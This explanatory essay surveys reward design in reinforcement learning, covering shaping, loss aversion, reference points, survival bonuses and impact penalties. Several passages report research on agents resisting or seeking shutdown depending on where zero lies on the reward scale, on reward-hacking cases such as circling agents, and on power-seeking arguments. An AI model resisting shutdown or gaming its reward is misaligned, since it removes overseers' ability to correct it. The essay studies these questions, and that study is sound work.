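A hiker who walks from one hut to another gains the same net height on every trail, because height depends only on location. Similarly, a force field is conservative if the work it does between two points is the same along every path, and such a field is the gradient of a potential. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) shows that the analogy with potential-based shaping is exact once discounting is built into the definitions. States are points on a graph, possible transitions are the links, and the shaping reward γΦ(next) − Φ(current) is the gradient of the potential Φ along a link. The return is the sum of rewards along a path, with later rewards discounted.

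Jenner and colleagues call a reward conservative if all endless paths from the same starting state have the same return. Every shaping term with a bounded potential is conservative because its sum telescopes. They also prove the converse, that every conservative reward is a shaping term for some bounded potential.

Their local test for path dependence compares two-step routes that share a start and an end, such as 10, 6, 10 and 10, 10, 10. The curl is the difference between the two routes' total rewards. It is 0 for the shaping term and −0.4 for both the plain change and a reward of 0.1 per unit held, as one would expect if the plain change is that reward in another form.

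A path-independent reward adds the same amount to every option the agent has, so it can't change which one the agent chooses and can't create a reference point. A reward must be path-dependent to create one, but that isn't enough, because nearly every useful reward is path-dependent, including a plain reward for holdings. Adding a shaping term won't remove a reference point that the original reward already contains.

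Ng and colleagues had also proved a kind of converse. If a designer knows nothing about how the environment behaves, no other form of added reward is sure to preserve the optimal policies. Jenner and colleagues need a weaker assumption, which allows the designer to know that many transitions are impossible, such as a robot on a grid jumping to a distant square. As long as the agent might be able to control which of the possible next states it reaches, bounded shaping terms are still the only additions sure to preserve the optimal policies.

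In a single known task, an added reward can preserve the optimal policies without being potential-based. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that such rewards exist in any non-trivial environment. The total added reward varies with what the agent does, but never enough to make a worse action look best.

An added reward of this sort can hide a reference point. Suppose the agent with linear utility over states loses 1 whenever it ends below its starting level. This penalty moves the probability of punishment above which the agent gives in from 0.57 for both threats to 0.625 for the compellent threat and 0.50 for the deterrent one. At a probability of 0.3, the agent defies both threats with or without the penalty. At 0.55, it would defy both without the penalty, but with the penalty it still refuses to hand over 4 units and no longer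 takes 4.

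## Which rewards for changes do create a reference point?

A reward for changes creates a reference point when it weighs gains and losses differently. Suppose an agent receives the increase whenever its holdings rise, and pays λ times the decrease whenever they fall. Without discounting, its total reward is

total reward = net change − (λ − 1) × (sum of all decreases)

Let U be the sum of all increases and D the sum of all decreases, both counted as positive amounts. The total reward is U − λD, which equals the net change, U − D, minus (λ − 1)D. At λ = 1 the last term vanishes and the total depends only on the starting and final values, as in the telescoping sums for plain changes. At any other λ, the total also depends on D, which can differ between paths with the same start and end.

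Suppose an agent with λ = 2 holds 10 units and can give up 4 now to receive 5 later. The trade would leave it with 11 units, but its total reward would be −8 + 5 = −3. Keeping the 10 units gives a reward of 0, so the agent refuses the trade. It would need 8 units back to break even, and more with discounting.

In the one-step example of the two threats, this agent again has a threshold of 0.57 for the compellent threat and 0.40 for the deterrent one, but the test with the box doesn't detect its reference point. By the time the agent decides, it holds 6 units whether the 4 in the box came from its own account or from a stranger, so its threshold is 0.40 in both runs. To detect the reference point, the experimenter has to change the number that the reward function subtracts. If the function records the previous holdings as 10, and the agent knows this, leaving the box alone scores −8 and the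 threshold rises to 0.57. Only the recorded level has changed, so the agent has a reference point.

*Incorporating Cognitive Biases into Reinforcement Learning for Financial Decision-Making* (He, 2026) gave this reward to a simulated trader. At each step, the trader's reward was the change in its portfolio's value, with losses multiplied by a factor λ between 1 and 3. The trader learned by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate, Q(s, a), of the return from each action in each state. With λ at 1.5 or 2, it did not consistently beat a trader with λ = 1, and at 2.5 and 3 its losses accumulated faster.

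This is weak evidence against loss aversion, because the price followed a random walk with no upward drift, so every strategy had an expected profit of zero. The best policy for any λ above 1 was still to own no shares, because the price changes had a standard deviation of 1 and each share held therefore brought an average weighted reward of about −0.4(λ − 1) per step. The trader would have had difficulty learning this, because its state included only the price range and not how many shares it had. Traders that started with 5 or 10 shares did make money, but that may only be because the simulated price happened to rise. He suggests that a better model might need reference points, but this reward already has one, the previous value of the portfolio.

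### Rewarding progress and ignoring retreat

A designer can also weigh losses less than gains. At λ = 0, the total reward is the sum of all increases. An agent whose holdings go back and forth between 6 and 10 receives a reward of 4 each time they rise and no penalty when they fall.

Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), when they trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal 1,000 meters away. They rewarded the agent for getting closer to the goal but didn't penalize it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. On a circle 40 meters across, every lap takes the bicycle 40 meters closer to the goal and 40 meters back, so 25 laps give as much reward for progress as a straight ride to the goal. An equal penalty for moving away would have removed the incentive to circle. Ng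 and colleagues trace well-known bugs of this sort to bonuses that are not potential-based.

An agent with λ = 0 has a reference point but no attachment to what it holds. Under the compellent threat it is indifferent, because handing over 4 units doesn't reduce its reward. Under the deterrent threat it takes the 4 units unless punishment is certain. An agent with λ = 0.5 has a threshold of 0.57 for the compellent threat and 0.73 for the deterrent one, so it is easier to compel than to deter. A reference point produces attachment to the status quo only if losses weigh more than gains or the value function has the right curvature.

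### Going in circles despite loss aversion

Curvature can also make a loss-averse agent trade in a cycle. *On the theory of reference-dependent preferences* (Munro and Sugden, 2001) gives an example with three bundles of two goods: (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1). The agent judges each swap by adding up the values of the changes in the two goods, measured from the bundle it currently holds.

| Swap | Change in first good | Change in second good | Total |
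|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) to (2, 2) | +12 | −10 | +2 |
| (2, 2) to (3, 1) | +12 | −10 | +2 |
| (3, 1) to (1, 3) | −14 | +17 | +3 |

The agent is loss-averse about both goods. For example, it gets a penalty of 13 for losing one unit of the first good, but a reward of only 12 for gaining one. Yet it accepts all three swaps and ends up where it began. This happens because of diminishing sensitivity. The agent gains two units of the first good one at a time, for a total reward of 24, and then loses both at once, for a penalty of only 14.

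Munro and Sugden point out that if reference points adjust quickly, people with such preferences would pass goods around endlessly, slowed only by transaction costs. A trader could also use such an agent as a money pump by charging a small fee for each swap. Because every lap adds 7 to its total reward, a reward maximizer with these values would seek out the loop even if it planned ahead, much as the bicycle agent did.

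Munro and Sugden rule out these loops with a condition they call weak acyclicity. If an agent is willing to make each swap in a chain from bundle x to bundle y, given what it holds at the time, then it must not strictly prefer x once it holds y. A stricter version requires that it not even be willing to go back. Weak acyclicity allows a status quo bias, and the stricter version requires one. The bicycle agent violates even the weak condition, because it is willing to ride away from the goal, which carries no penalty, and then strictly prefers to ride back.

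Loss aversion without curvature always satisfies weak acyclicity. Over a closed loop, the net change in every good is zero, so the total value of the swaps is −(λ − 1) times the sum of the decreases, each weighted by the importance of the good. If λ is at least 1, this total can't be positive, so the agent can't accept every swap while strictly preferring one of them.

A curved utility function can satisfy the condition too. In one case of Munro and Sugden's own model, an agent that holds (r₁, r₂) accepts (x₁, x₂) if

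r₁/√x₁ + r₂/√x₂ < √r₁ + √r₂

This agent refuses to move from (1, 3) to (2, 2), since 2.83 is more than 2.73, and it also refuses to move from (2, 2) to (1, 3). But it accepts a small swap from (1, 3) to (1.1, 2.9), and a series of such swaps takes it to (2, 2), where it stops. It can't return, because every swap it accepts raises √x₁ + √x₂, which acts as its long-run ranking. So an agent may refuse a large change but accept the same change in small steps, if its long-run ranking favors the destination.

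### What the agent compares its holdings with

So far, the agent has compared its holdings with those of the previous step. It might instead compare them with its starting level, its expectations or another agent's payoff. The choice determines whether the agent gets used to a loss.

Suppose an agent with λ = 2 and no curvature has lost 4 of its 10 units to a threatener, who had 6 and now has 10. The agent can try to take the units back. If it succeeds, it has 10 and the threatener has 6. If it is punished, it has 3 and the threatener keeps 10. The table gives the probability of punishment at which the agent stops trying. An agent with linear utility over its own holdings stops at 0.57.

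| Reference point | Just after the loss | Long after the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Previous state | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Starting state | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Expectation, as an average of past holdings | 0.57 | falls toward 0.40 |
| Threatener's holdings | 0.67 | 0.67 while the threatener has 10 |

If the reference point is the previous state, it drops right after the loss, so regaining the 4 units is an ordinary gain worth 4. If the reference point is the starting state, it doesn't move, and regaining the units is still worth 8 many steps later. The second agent therefore keeps trying to reverse the loss at risks that the first agent would refuse.

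An agent whose reference point is based on expectations adapts gradually. If the reference point is a moving average that keeps 95 percent of its old value at each step, it has fallen about halfway after 14 steps, and the threshold is then 0.50. People seem to adapt quickly. Munro and Sugden cite an experiment by Jack Knetsch in which owning a mug or a chocolate bar for a few minutes was enough to make people prefer it. But the status quo is not always clear. For someone walking up to the news-stand to buy their daily newspaper, it could be having the paper, as usual, or having the money. Munro and Sugden favor treating current possessions as the status quo in a short series of trades, and customary consumption as the status quo for purchases repeated over many periods.

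When an agent's expectations set its reference point, it can end up doing whatever it expected to do. Suppose the agent still has its 10 units, faces the compellent threat, and knows that the probability of punishment is 0.42. If it expects to yield, its reference point is 6. Yielding then scores 0 and defying scores −0.2, so it yields. If it expects to defy, its reference point is its average holdings after defying, about 7.1. Yielding then scores −2.1 and defying scores −1.7, so it defies.

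If the agent compares itself with the threatener, the loss lowers its reward for as long as the threatener stays ahead. The agent could also raise its reward by destroying what the threatener has. But the threatener's current holdings are part of the world state, so this agent has a utility function over states. It would have a reference point in the strict sense only if the comparison used past payoffs.

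In *Loss Aversion Fosters Coordination Among Independent Reinforcement Learners*, Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla (2020) had two Q-learners repeatedly choose between a high and a low reward, with neither getting anything if both chose the same one. Each agent's reward fell by α times the amount by which the other had out-earned it over the last two rounds. With α = 0.5, pairs learned to take turns at the high reward within 10,000 rounds. Without the penalty, they did so reliably only with a very high discount factor, a low learning rate and more than 100,000 rounds, whereas human pairs need about 25. Because the penalty covers only two rounds, it disappears soon after the payoffs even out.

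### Adding the reference point to the state

An agent with a reference point may be unable to choose well from the world state alone, because its best choice can depend on its past reward, which the world state may not show. Suppose an agent judges its total reward from a reference point of 0, with λ = 2.25 and an exponent of 0.88, and its last decision is whether to accept a coin flip that wins or loses 4 units. If it is 4 ahead, accepting is worth 3.1 and refusing 3.4, so it refuses. If it is 4 behind, accepting is worth −7.0 and refusing −7.6, so it accepts.

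Adding the reference point to the state makes the problem an ordinary Markov decision process again, as long as a fixed rule updates the reference point. A starting level adds one constant to the state, and a moving average adds one number that changes. When the reference point is the previous state, nothing needs to be added if the reward is defined on transitions.

Lepel and Barakat (2024) prove in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* that, for agents that judge their total reward over a whole episode, a policy that uses the current state, the time and the reward accumulated so far can do as well as any policy that uses the full history. Tracking the accumulated reward still doesn't make the problem an ordinary decision process, because cumulative prospect theory, the 1992 version of prospect theory, also distorts probabilities. As a result, the value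 of a state no longer equals the expected next reward plus the expected value of the next state, and the best policy may have to choose at random.

Lepel and Barakat therefore use a policy gradient method, in which the agent plays many episodes and becomes more likely to repeat the actions from high-scoring ones. They score each episode by prospect theory instead of by its total reward. In one test, the agent chose between a certain gain of 2 and an even chance of gaining 5 or nothing. In another, the same amounts were losses. With λ = 2.5, an exponent of 0.6 and a reference point of 0, the agent took the certain gain but gambled on the loss. An ordinary agent gambled on the gain and took the certain loss, and one with a conventional aversion to risk took the certain option both times.

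The two tests offer different rewards, so they don't isolate the effect of the reference point, as changing only the reference point would have. If the reference point in the first test were 5 instead of 0, the certain 2 would become a loss of 3, and the formula would favor the gamble. Lepel and Barakat did vary the reference point for an agent trading Bitcoin, and lower reference points led to higher scores. But they measured the scores from the reference point, so the scores would have risen even if the agent had made the same trades.

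*Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) compares several reference points in seven two-player games. Prospect-theory agents played each other and ordinary reward maximizers. The prospect-theory agents' reference point was a moving average of their own payoffs, a moving average of the opponent's payoffs, or a level based on the values they had learned. Waldner and colleagues sorted the reference point into five bins and added the bin to the state. With a memory of the last two rounds, that made 16 × 5 = 80 states.

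They also counted how often prospect theory made a learner pick a different action from the one it would have picked using untransformed values. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this almost never happened, and most pairs ended up defecting whatever the reference point. In repeated Chicken, the rate exceeded 7 percent in some pairings, and in a game designed to cause problems for prospect-theory players it approached 50 percent. These rates combine the effects of the reference point, curvature and distorted probabilities, so they don't measure how much the reference point alone contributed.

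In Chicken, each player can swerve or drive straight on, and if neither swerves, both lose 10. When two prospect-theory agents knew the payoffs in advance, they crashed repeatedly with all three kinds of reference point. They crashed because each assumed that the other would respond in the best way to its own move, and so expected 1 from driving on and −1 from swerving. An ordinary reward maximizer with the same assumption would crash too. Waldner and colleagues found no clear winner in this game between ordinary maximizers and prospect-theory agents that learned by experience.

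### Comparisons that don't create a reference point

A reward can compare outcomes with some level and still not create a reference point. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, trained a small language model, Gemma 2B, on the sum of two scores, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They first transformed the harmlessness score r:

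ln(r + 1) if r > 0, and 2r if r ≤ 0

A shortfall below zero counts double, and each further improvement above zero counts less than the last. A larger model compared answers from a model trained this way with those from a model trained on the plain sum. Excluding ties, it preferred the first model's answers 75 percent of the time for harmlessness and 52 percent for helpfulness. Without the double weight on shortfalls, helpfulness dropped sharply because the model often dodged the question.

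The formula resembles loss aversion, but its zero point is fixed regardless of what the model had before. An agent with a fixed kink at 6 units, which gives double weight to every unit below 6, behaves similarly. Its threshold is 0.40 for both threats because the designer sets the kink and the agent's history doesn't move it.

The agents in Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, in *The pursuit of happiness*, make comparisons that do not distinguish gains from losses. Their reward is a weighted sum of three terms:

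w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

Here r is the task's own reward, Q is the agent's current estimate for the action it took, and ρ is a fixed aspiration level. In an endless task, subtracting ρ changes no choice, as with any constant. The expectation term changes more. Once the Q-learner's estimates have settled, Q appears on both sides of the equation, and solving for it gives

Q = [(w₁ + w₂ + w₃)r − w₃ρ + γ × (best next Q)] / (1 + w₂)

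The agent acts as if its discount factor were γ/(1 + w₂). With γ = 0.99 and w₂ = 1, that is 0.495, so the agent is much more short-sighted, but it still has no reference point.

The comparisons nonetheless helped the agents learn. In a small grid world where the food moved every 1,250 steps, an agent rewarded only for food collected an average of 840 units over its lifetime. An agent with only the aspiration term collected 2,669, and one with both comparisons collected 2,846. The aspiration term makes places without food look worse than places the agent hasn't tried, so the agent explores. But in a larger grid where reaching the food sent the agent back to its starting area, an agent with only this term came to rate that area so low that it began to avoid the food.

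In a simpler demonstration with four locations, Dubey and colleagues moved the food after 50 steps. The agent whose reward included no comparisons had come to value the old location so highly that its estimate of that location's value took a long time to fall, and it still hadn't found the food 50 steps after the move. The agents whose rewards included comparisons valued the old location far less and all left it sooner.

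## Can an agent without a reference point still cling to what it holds?

An agent without a reference point can still try hard to keep what it has if losing it would make the future much worse. The clearest case is a loss that ends the agent's run. How bad ending the run is depends on where the designer set zero on the reward scale.

### The zero of the reward scale

Suppose an agent holds 10 units and receives a reward of 0.1 per unit at every step, with γ = 0.9. It earns 1 per step, which adds up to a discounted total of 10 over an endless task. If someone shuts the agent down, it enters an *absorbing state*, which it can never leave, and receives no more reward, so termination is worth 0.

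If we now subtract 2 from every reward, staying on is worth −10 and termination is still worth 0, because the agent loses the 2 only on steps when it is running. Shutdown is then the better outcome, so "comply or be shut off" is no longer a threat. The subtraction would change no choice if every policy ran equally long.

Smaller constants matter too. Suppose someone demands 4 of the agent's 10 units and will shut it off with probability p if it refuses.

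| Constant added to each reward | Value of yielding | Value of keeping 10 units | Yielding threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 16 | 20 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 6 | 10 | 0.40 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 5 | 0.80 |
| −2 | −14 | −10 | none: it defies even certain shutdown |

The thresholds are the same if the agent starts with 6 units and the threat is meant to stop it from taking 4 more, so the constant doesn't create a reference point. If the punishment is a permanent fine of 7 units instead of shutdown, the threshold is 0.57 in every row.

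In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove a general version of this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment but that no computer could run. AIXI's probabilities for its next observation can add up to less than 1. They interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies and observes nothing more. They prove that, for an agent maximizing reward, dying is equivalent to entering a state it can never leave, where the reward is always 0, even though nobody wrote that 0 into the agent.

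Two theorems follow for a version of the agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative and some other action has a positive value, the agent avoids any action that is certain to kill it. If all rewards are negative, it takes such a fatal action whenever one is available. Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore changes death from the worst possible outcome to the best.

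Martin and colleagues suggest using this as a tripwire, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough, though they warn that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down, and argue that the design can overcome the objection that such AIs would manipulate people into shutting them down. The effective threat against such an agent would be to keep it running.

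Another of the theorems affects how to test for a reference point. AIXI can't observe its own death, so each risk it survives makes it more confident that the environment is safe. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that the threatener never acts and that it shuts the agent off after 40 percent of refusals. The agent estimates the risk that refusing gets it shut off at 0.20 initially, 0.15 after surviving one refusal, and about 0.03 after surviving five. If it refuses only when the risk is below 0.18, it would yield with no history of refusals but refuse if it had already survived one. Its history changes its choice through its beliefs, so an experimenter who varies the history must keep those beliefs fixed.

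### Survival bonuses in practice

Designers of simulated robots often end an episode when the robot falls over, which gives falling an implicit value of 0. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) warns that if all the other rewards are negative, ending the episode as early as possible may be a good strategy. The usual remedy is a constant bonus for every step survived. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) tried bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a simulated walker and found that 1 worked best. With no bonus, the agent had too much difficulty discovering a basic walking gait, and with a bonus of 5, it collected the bonus and neglected the rest of the task. *HuMBLE* (2026), on robot locomotion, still includes a constant survival reward to discourage early termination and keep the total reward positive.

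A survival bonus can also arise by accident. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) examined imitation learning in which a second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish the agent's behavior from an expert's, and the agent is rewarded when its behavior is classified as the expert's. One common formula for this reward is never negative, so the agent can earn reward just by surviving longer. To measure the effect of this bonus alone, the researchers used an untrained discriminator that always output 0.5, giving a constant reward of about 0.69 per step. Without any demonstrations, a simulated hopping robot reached about a third of the expert's score.

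The same formula failed on a robot arm that had to finish its task quickly, because finishing ended the rewards. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this survival bias. It uses the term termination bias for the opposite problem, in which an agent ends the episode early to escape negative rewards. Kostrikov and colleagues addressed this by also learning a reward for the absorbing state, instead of letting it default to 0.

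The constant may be arbitrary when a reward comes from human judgments. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers a function learned from people's preferences between segments of behavior. Adding a constant to the function doesn't change how well it fits those preferences. But if a designer uses the function as a reward in tasks of varying length, the constant can determine whether ending the task is desirable. The agent might then resist or welcome shutdown, even though nobody expressed a preference about it.

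### Caution and gambling near ruin

Termination can also make an agent look loss-averse when nobody is threatening it. Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, studies an agent that holds a whole number of units and is permanently ruined if its holdings fall to zero or below. At each step it can take a safe action, which changes its holdings by a fixed amount, or a gamble, which wins one amount with probability p and otherwise loses another. Its reward is the change in its holdings, with gains and losses weighted equally. Ruin has a fixed value that is zero or negative. Chen computed the best policy for 495 combinations of these settings.

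In the baseline case, holdings tend to grow. The safe action adds 1 unit, while the gamble wins 24 with probability 0.65 and loses 30 otherwise, for an average gain of 5.1. The discount factor is 0.95 and ruin is worth −100. The agent still plays safe when it has 30 units or fewer, because a single loss would ruin it, and gambles when it has more.

Where holdings tend to shrink, the pattern reverses. In Chen's main example, the safe action loses 16 units, while the gamble wins 30 with probability 0.4 and otherwise loses 50, for an average loss of 18. Ruin is worth −100,000. The agent gambles when it has 16 units or fewer. At 16 units, the safe action leads to ruin on the next step, but winning the gamble takes the agent to 46 and lets it delay ruin by at least three more steps, which is valuable because of discounting. In all 69 settings of this kind, the agent gambled in the states nearest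 ruin.

This depends on ruin being bad enough. If ruin were worth 0 in the same example, the agent with 16 units would take the safe action and end its run with a loss of 16, because it would lose 18 on average by gambling, before counting any later losses. The zero of the reward scale therefore determines whether the agent tries to avoid ruin or to reach it sooner.

Chen measures the agent's sensitivity to losses by the ratio

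λ*(S) = (fall in value after losing the gamble) / (rise in value after winning it)

where S is the agent's current holdings. In the baseline case λ* peaks near 30 units and then settles at about 2.23, close to Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25 for people. Chen derives a formula for this plateau:

plateau = (z^(−r) − 1) / (1 − z), where γ[pz + (1 − p)z^(−r)] = 1 and 0 < z < 1

Here r is the size of the loss divided by the size of the win. Far from ruin, the agent always gambles, and its value approaches a ceiling of 5.1/(1 − 0.95) = 102 in the baseline case. The risk of ruin keeps its value slightly below the ceiling. A win multiplies this shortfall by z, and a loss multiplies it by z^(−r). Today's shortfall must equal the discounted average of tomorrow's possible shortfalls, which gives the equation for z.

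With equal gains and losses, r = 1 and the plateau simplifies to 1/z. For p = 0.65 and γ = 0.95, the equation becomes

0.6175z² − z + 0.3325 = 0

The root between 0 and 1 is about 0.467, so the plateau is about 2.14. A win removes 53 percent of the shortfall, and a loss of the same size increases it by 114 percent. The resemblance to the human figure depends on the settings, since the plateau is 1.55 at p = 0.55 and 4.34 at p = 0.80. Multiplying all the stakes by the same factor doesn't change the plateau. Across the 343 growth cases that Chen solved numerically, the formula's median error is 0.14 percent.

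An agent can also learn this behavior by trial and error. Chen trained a Q-learner for 500,000 episodes without giving it the odds. Its estimated values correlated with the exact values at 0.98 in the growth example and 1.00 in the other, and it showed the same caution and the same gambling near ruin.

Chen cautions that λ* is a ratio of slopes in the value function, not an estimate of the psychological parameter, so a plateau of 2.23 does not mean that the agent weighs losses 2.23 times as heavily when it chooses. The ratio leaves out the immediate reward, which is nearly all that matters when the agent is far from ruin. In the baseline case, each additional 24 units shrinks the shortfall by about 40 percent, so a rich agent that loses 30 units is worse off by little more than 30, and it takes the gamble. An agent with λ = 2.25 and no curvature values the same gamble at 0.65 × 24 − 2.25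 × 0.35 × 30, or about −8, and refuses it however rich it is.

Chen also states that reference dependence and the endowment effect lie outside the model. The result of the test in the first section is consistent with this. An agent holding 40 units gambles in both cases when the only change is whether its record shows a win of 24 or a loss of 30, because its best action depends only on its current holdings.

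The prospect of ruin makes an agent cling to its holdings under a threat when yielding would also ruin it, but can make it yield more readily when only punishment would. In the example of the two threats, suppose ruin is worth −20 and the agent needs 5 units at the end of the step to avoid it. Only punishment would ruin the agent, so its threshold for yielding falls from 0.57 to 4/30, or about 0.13. If it needs 8 units, yielding would ruin it too, so it holds out unless punishment is certain. These thresholds are the same for the compellent and the deterrent threat.

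### Survival budgets

In Chen's model, a loss counts in full even if it exceeds what the agent has. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study agents with limited liability in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*. These agents can't lose more than their remaining budget. Rewards add to the budget or reduce it, and the agent must stop when the budget reaches zero.

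The main example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction. It can ask for more detail, which always earns 1. A moderate answer earns 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses 20, and a very detailed answer earns 10 with probability 0.95 and otherwise loses 100. The moderate answer has the highest expected reward, 7 compared with 4.5 for the very detailed one. But if the assistant has a budget of 10 and one round left, it can lose at most 10, so its expected reward is 9 for the very detailed answer and only 8 for the moderate one. It therefore gives the very detailed answer, and the user bears any loss beyond 10.

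With a low budget and many rounds left, the assistant asks for more detail, because it would lose all the later rewards if it ran out early. With a large budget, it gives the moderate answer. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that an agent with a large enough budget always chooses by expected reward. They also note that a larger penalty for the worst outcome wouldn't deter an agent with a low budget, since the agent would never bear it. The designer would have to reward a different action.

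Five language models faced a similar problem. Each had $1 and could choose between a certain $1 and a coin flip that won or lost $10. With three rounds to play, flipping the coin first gives an expected final sum of $6.875, compared with $6.50 for taking the certain dollar first. With ten rounds, the certain dollar is the better start. Three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, chose the coin in the short game and the dollar in the long one. Two non-reasoning models took the dollar in both games, as did the reasoning models when told to think as little as possible.

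Jarne Ornia and colleagues present this as a qualitative check, not as statistical evidence. The choices also wouldn't reveal loss aversion, because an agent that counted every loss double but couldn't lose more than it had would make the same first choice as the reasoning models in both games.

### Keeping options open

Holdings can be worth more than their current use because the agent might need them later. Suppose that, after the threat, an agent with at least 10 units has an even chance of being able to turn 10 units into 18. Its 10 units are then worth 14 on average, while 6 units are still worth 6 and 3 still worth 3. Its threshold rises from 0.57 to (14 − 6)/(14 − 3), or about 0.73. It now resists a demand for 4 of its 10 units more strongly, but if it starts with 6 it is just as hard to deter from taking 4 more, because 10 units offer the same later opportunity whether or not it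 already has them.

A common argument about shutdown has the same basis. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) explains that an agent can't achieve most goals once it is off, so staying on is useful under a wide range of reward functions, even if none of them rewards survival directly. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) similarly notes that an agent seeking power will avoid shutdown under nearly every definition of power, because an agent that can't act has no power. But an agent whose rewards are negative at every step would do better to stop, even though it has many options while it is on.

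*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the assumptions behind this kind of argument must be developed and defended further before they can support worries about existential risk. One can calculate the incentive for a particular agent from its reward and what it could do if it stayed on, but a general claim about powerful AI systems also requires assumptions about which rewards they will have.

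*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* also describes an agent that stays on for a different reason. If its designer wants it to shut down and it receives some reward for each step toward shutdown, it may stay on indefinitely to keep collecting that reward, much as the bicycle agent circled instead of riding to its goal.

### Not knowing what a thing is worth

An agent may also hold on to an object because it isn't sure how much the object is worth. *Caution and Reference Effects* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2024) proposes a model called Cautious Utility, in which a person has several utility functions and values each option at the lowest amount of money that any of them assigns it. Suppose someone thinks a mug is worth either $1 or $2. As a buyer, the person fears that it is worth only $1 and pays no more than that. As a seller, the person fears giving up something worth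 $2 and asks for at least that. The person shows an endowment effect even though both utility functions treat gains and losses alike.

A cautious agent can also refuse to swap a mug for a chocolate bar and refuse the reverse swap. It only needs to think the mug could be worth either twice as much as the bar or half as much.

Suppose a threatener wants the mug and will take 3 coins with probability p if the agent refuses. If the agent has the mug, giving it up counts as a loss of 2 coins, so the agent yields once p reaches 2/3. If the agent doesn't have a mug and the threat is meant to stop it from taking one, the mug counts as a gain of 1 coin, so the agent yields once p reaches 1/3. An agent that knew the mug was worth 1.5 coins would yield to either threat once p reached 1/2. Caution therefore makes the agent both harder to compel and easier to deter. Loss aversion without curvature does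 not have both effects.

But this agent does have a reference point. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues apply caution to changes from a given starting point, as prospect theory does, but their model uses several utility functions and undistorted probabilities, and it needs no extra weight on losses. In their example, a chooser who gets either a mug or money as a gift asks for $1, while a seller facing the same final outcomes asks for $2. If the agent instead applied caution to its total holdings, it would always value a mug it might end up with at $1. It would then buy and sell at that price and have a threshold of 1/3 for both threats. Uncertainty about value therefore produces the endowment effect only when the agent also has a reference point.

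Some evidence suggests that caution explains people's behavior better than loss aversion does. If both the endowment effect and the refusal of even bets came from overweighting losses, people who showed one should tend to show the other. According to Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, Chapman and colleagues found no positive relationship in four large representative samples, although two other studies found a mild one in more specific samples. They also cite a review of 45 studies in which the gap between buying and selling prices was largest for goods that people rarely trade and smallest for forms of money, and a study by Weaver and Frederick in which telling people a market price between typical buying and selling prices greatly reduced the gap. Cautious Utility predicts both patterns. Loss aversion can accommodate them only if losing an unfamiliar object hurts more than losing a familiar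 one. However, Cautious Utility is new, and Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers haven't yet tested it as rigorously as its rivals.

### Experiments that separate these causes from loss aversion

Someone who only sees an agent refuse to hand over 4 units can't tell why, but an experimenter who controls the environment can remove one possible cause at a time. The table compares an agent that has only the cause in question with a loss-averse agent that has λ = 2, no curvature and a reference point at its current holdings. Where there are two thresholds, the compellent one comes first.

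| Possible cause | Experiment | Agent with only this cause | Loss-averse agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown ends its rewards | Punish with a fine of 7 units instead | 0.57 and 0.57 | 0.57 and 0.40 |
| Ruin is close | Far from ruin, offer Chen's gamble: win 24 (p = 0.65) or lose 30 | accepts | refuses |
| Its budget may run out | Let it go into debt and continue, then offer an even chance of winning 10 or losing 6 | accepts | refuses |
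| It may need the units later | Withdraw the later opportunity | 0.57 and 0.57 | 0.57 and 0.40 |
| It is unsure what the mug is worth | Tell it that the mug is worth 1.5 coins | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.25 |

The compellent threat alone would not distinguish any of these agents from the loss-averse one, because they all have the same compellent threshold once the experimenter has removed the cause. The experimenter would also need a deterrent threat or a gamble that mixes gains and losses. The agent must also believe that the cause has been removed. If it still expects to be shut down when its budget reaches zero, for instance, it may refuse the even chance of winning 10 or losing 6 without being loss-averse.

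An agent may have several of these causes at once, so the result of one experiment doesn't rule out the other causes. If a gap between the two thresholds remains after the experimenter has removed all five causes, loss aversion becomes more likely, though any disadvantage of acting itself and a dislike of enriching the threatener can also produce a gap. Changing only the level the agent counts from, as in the earlier test with the box, would then settle whether it has a reference point.

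## What reference points do impact penalties add?

An impact penalty gives an agent a reference point chosen by its designer. The agent still earns reward for its task, but it loses reward for any difference between the actual world and a comparison state called the baseline. The baseline may be the world as the agent found it, as it would be if the agent had never acted, or as it would be if the agent had skipped its last action. An agent with the wrong baseline may stop people from changing things, or undo its own work once it has collected the reward.

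### Why designers penalize change

A reward for a task usually leaves out most of what the designer cares about. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that should get from A to B as fast as possible, with a vase on the shortest path. The agent breaks the vase because walking around it takes longer and the reward doesn't depend on whether the vase survives. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but would then have to think of everything else the agent might break.

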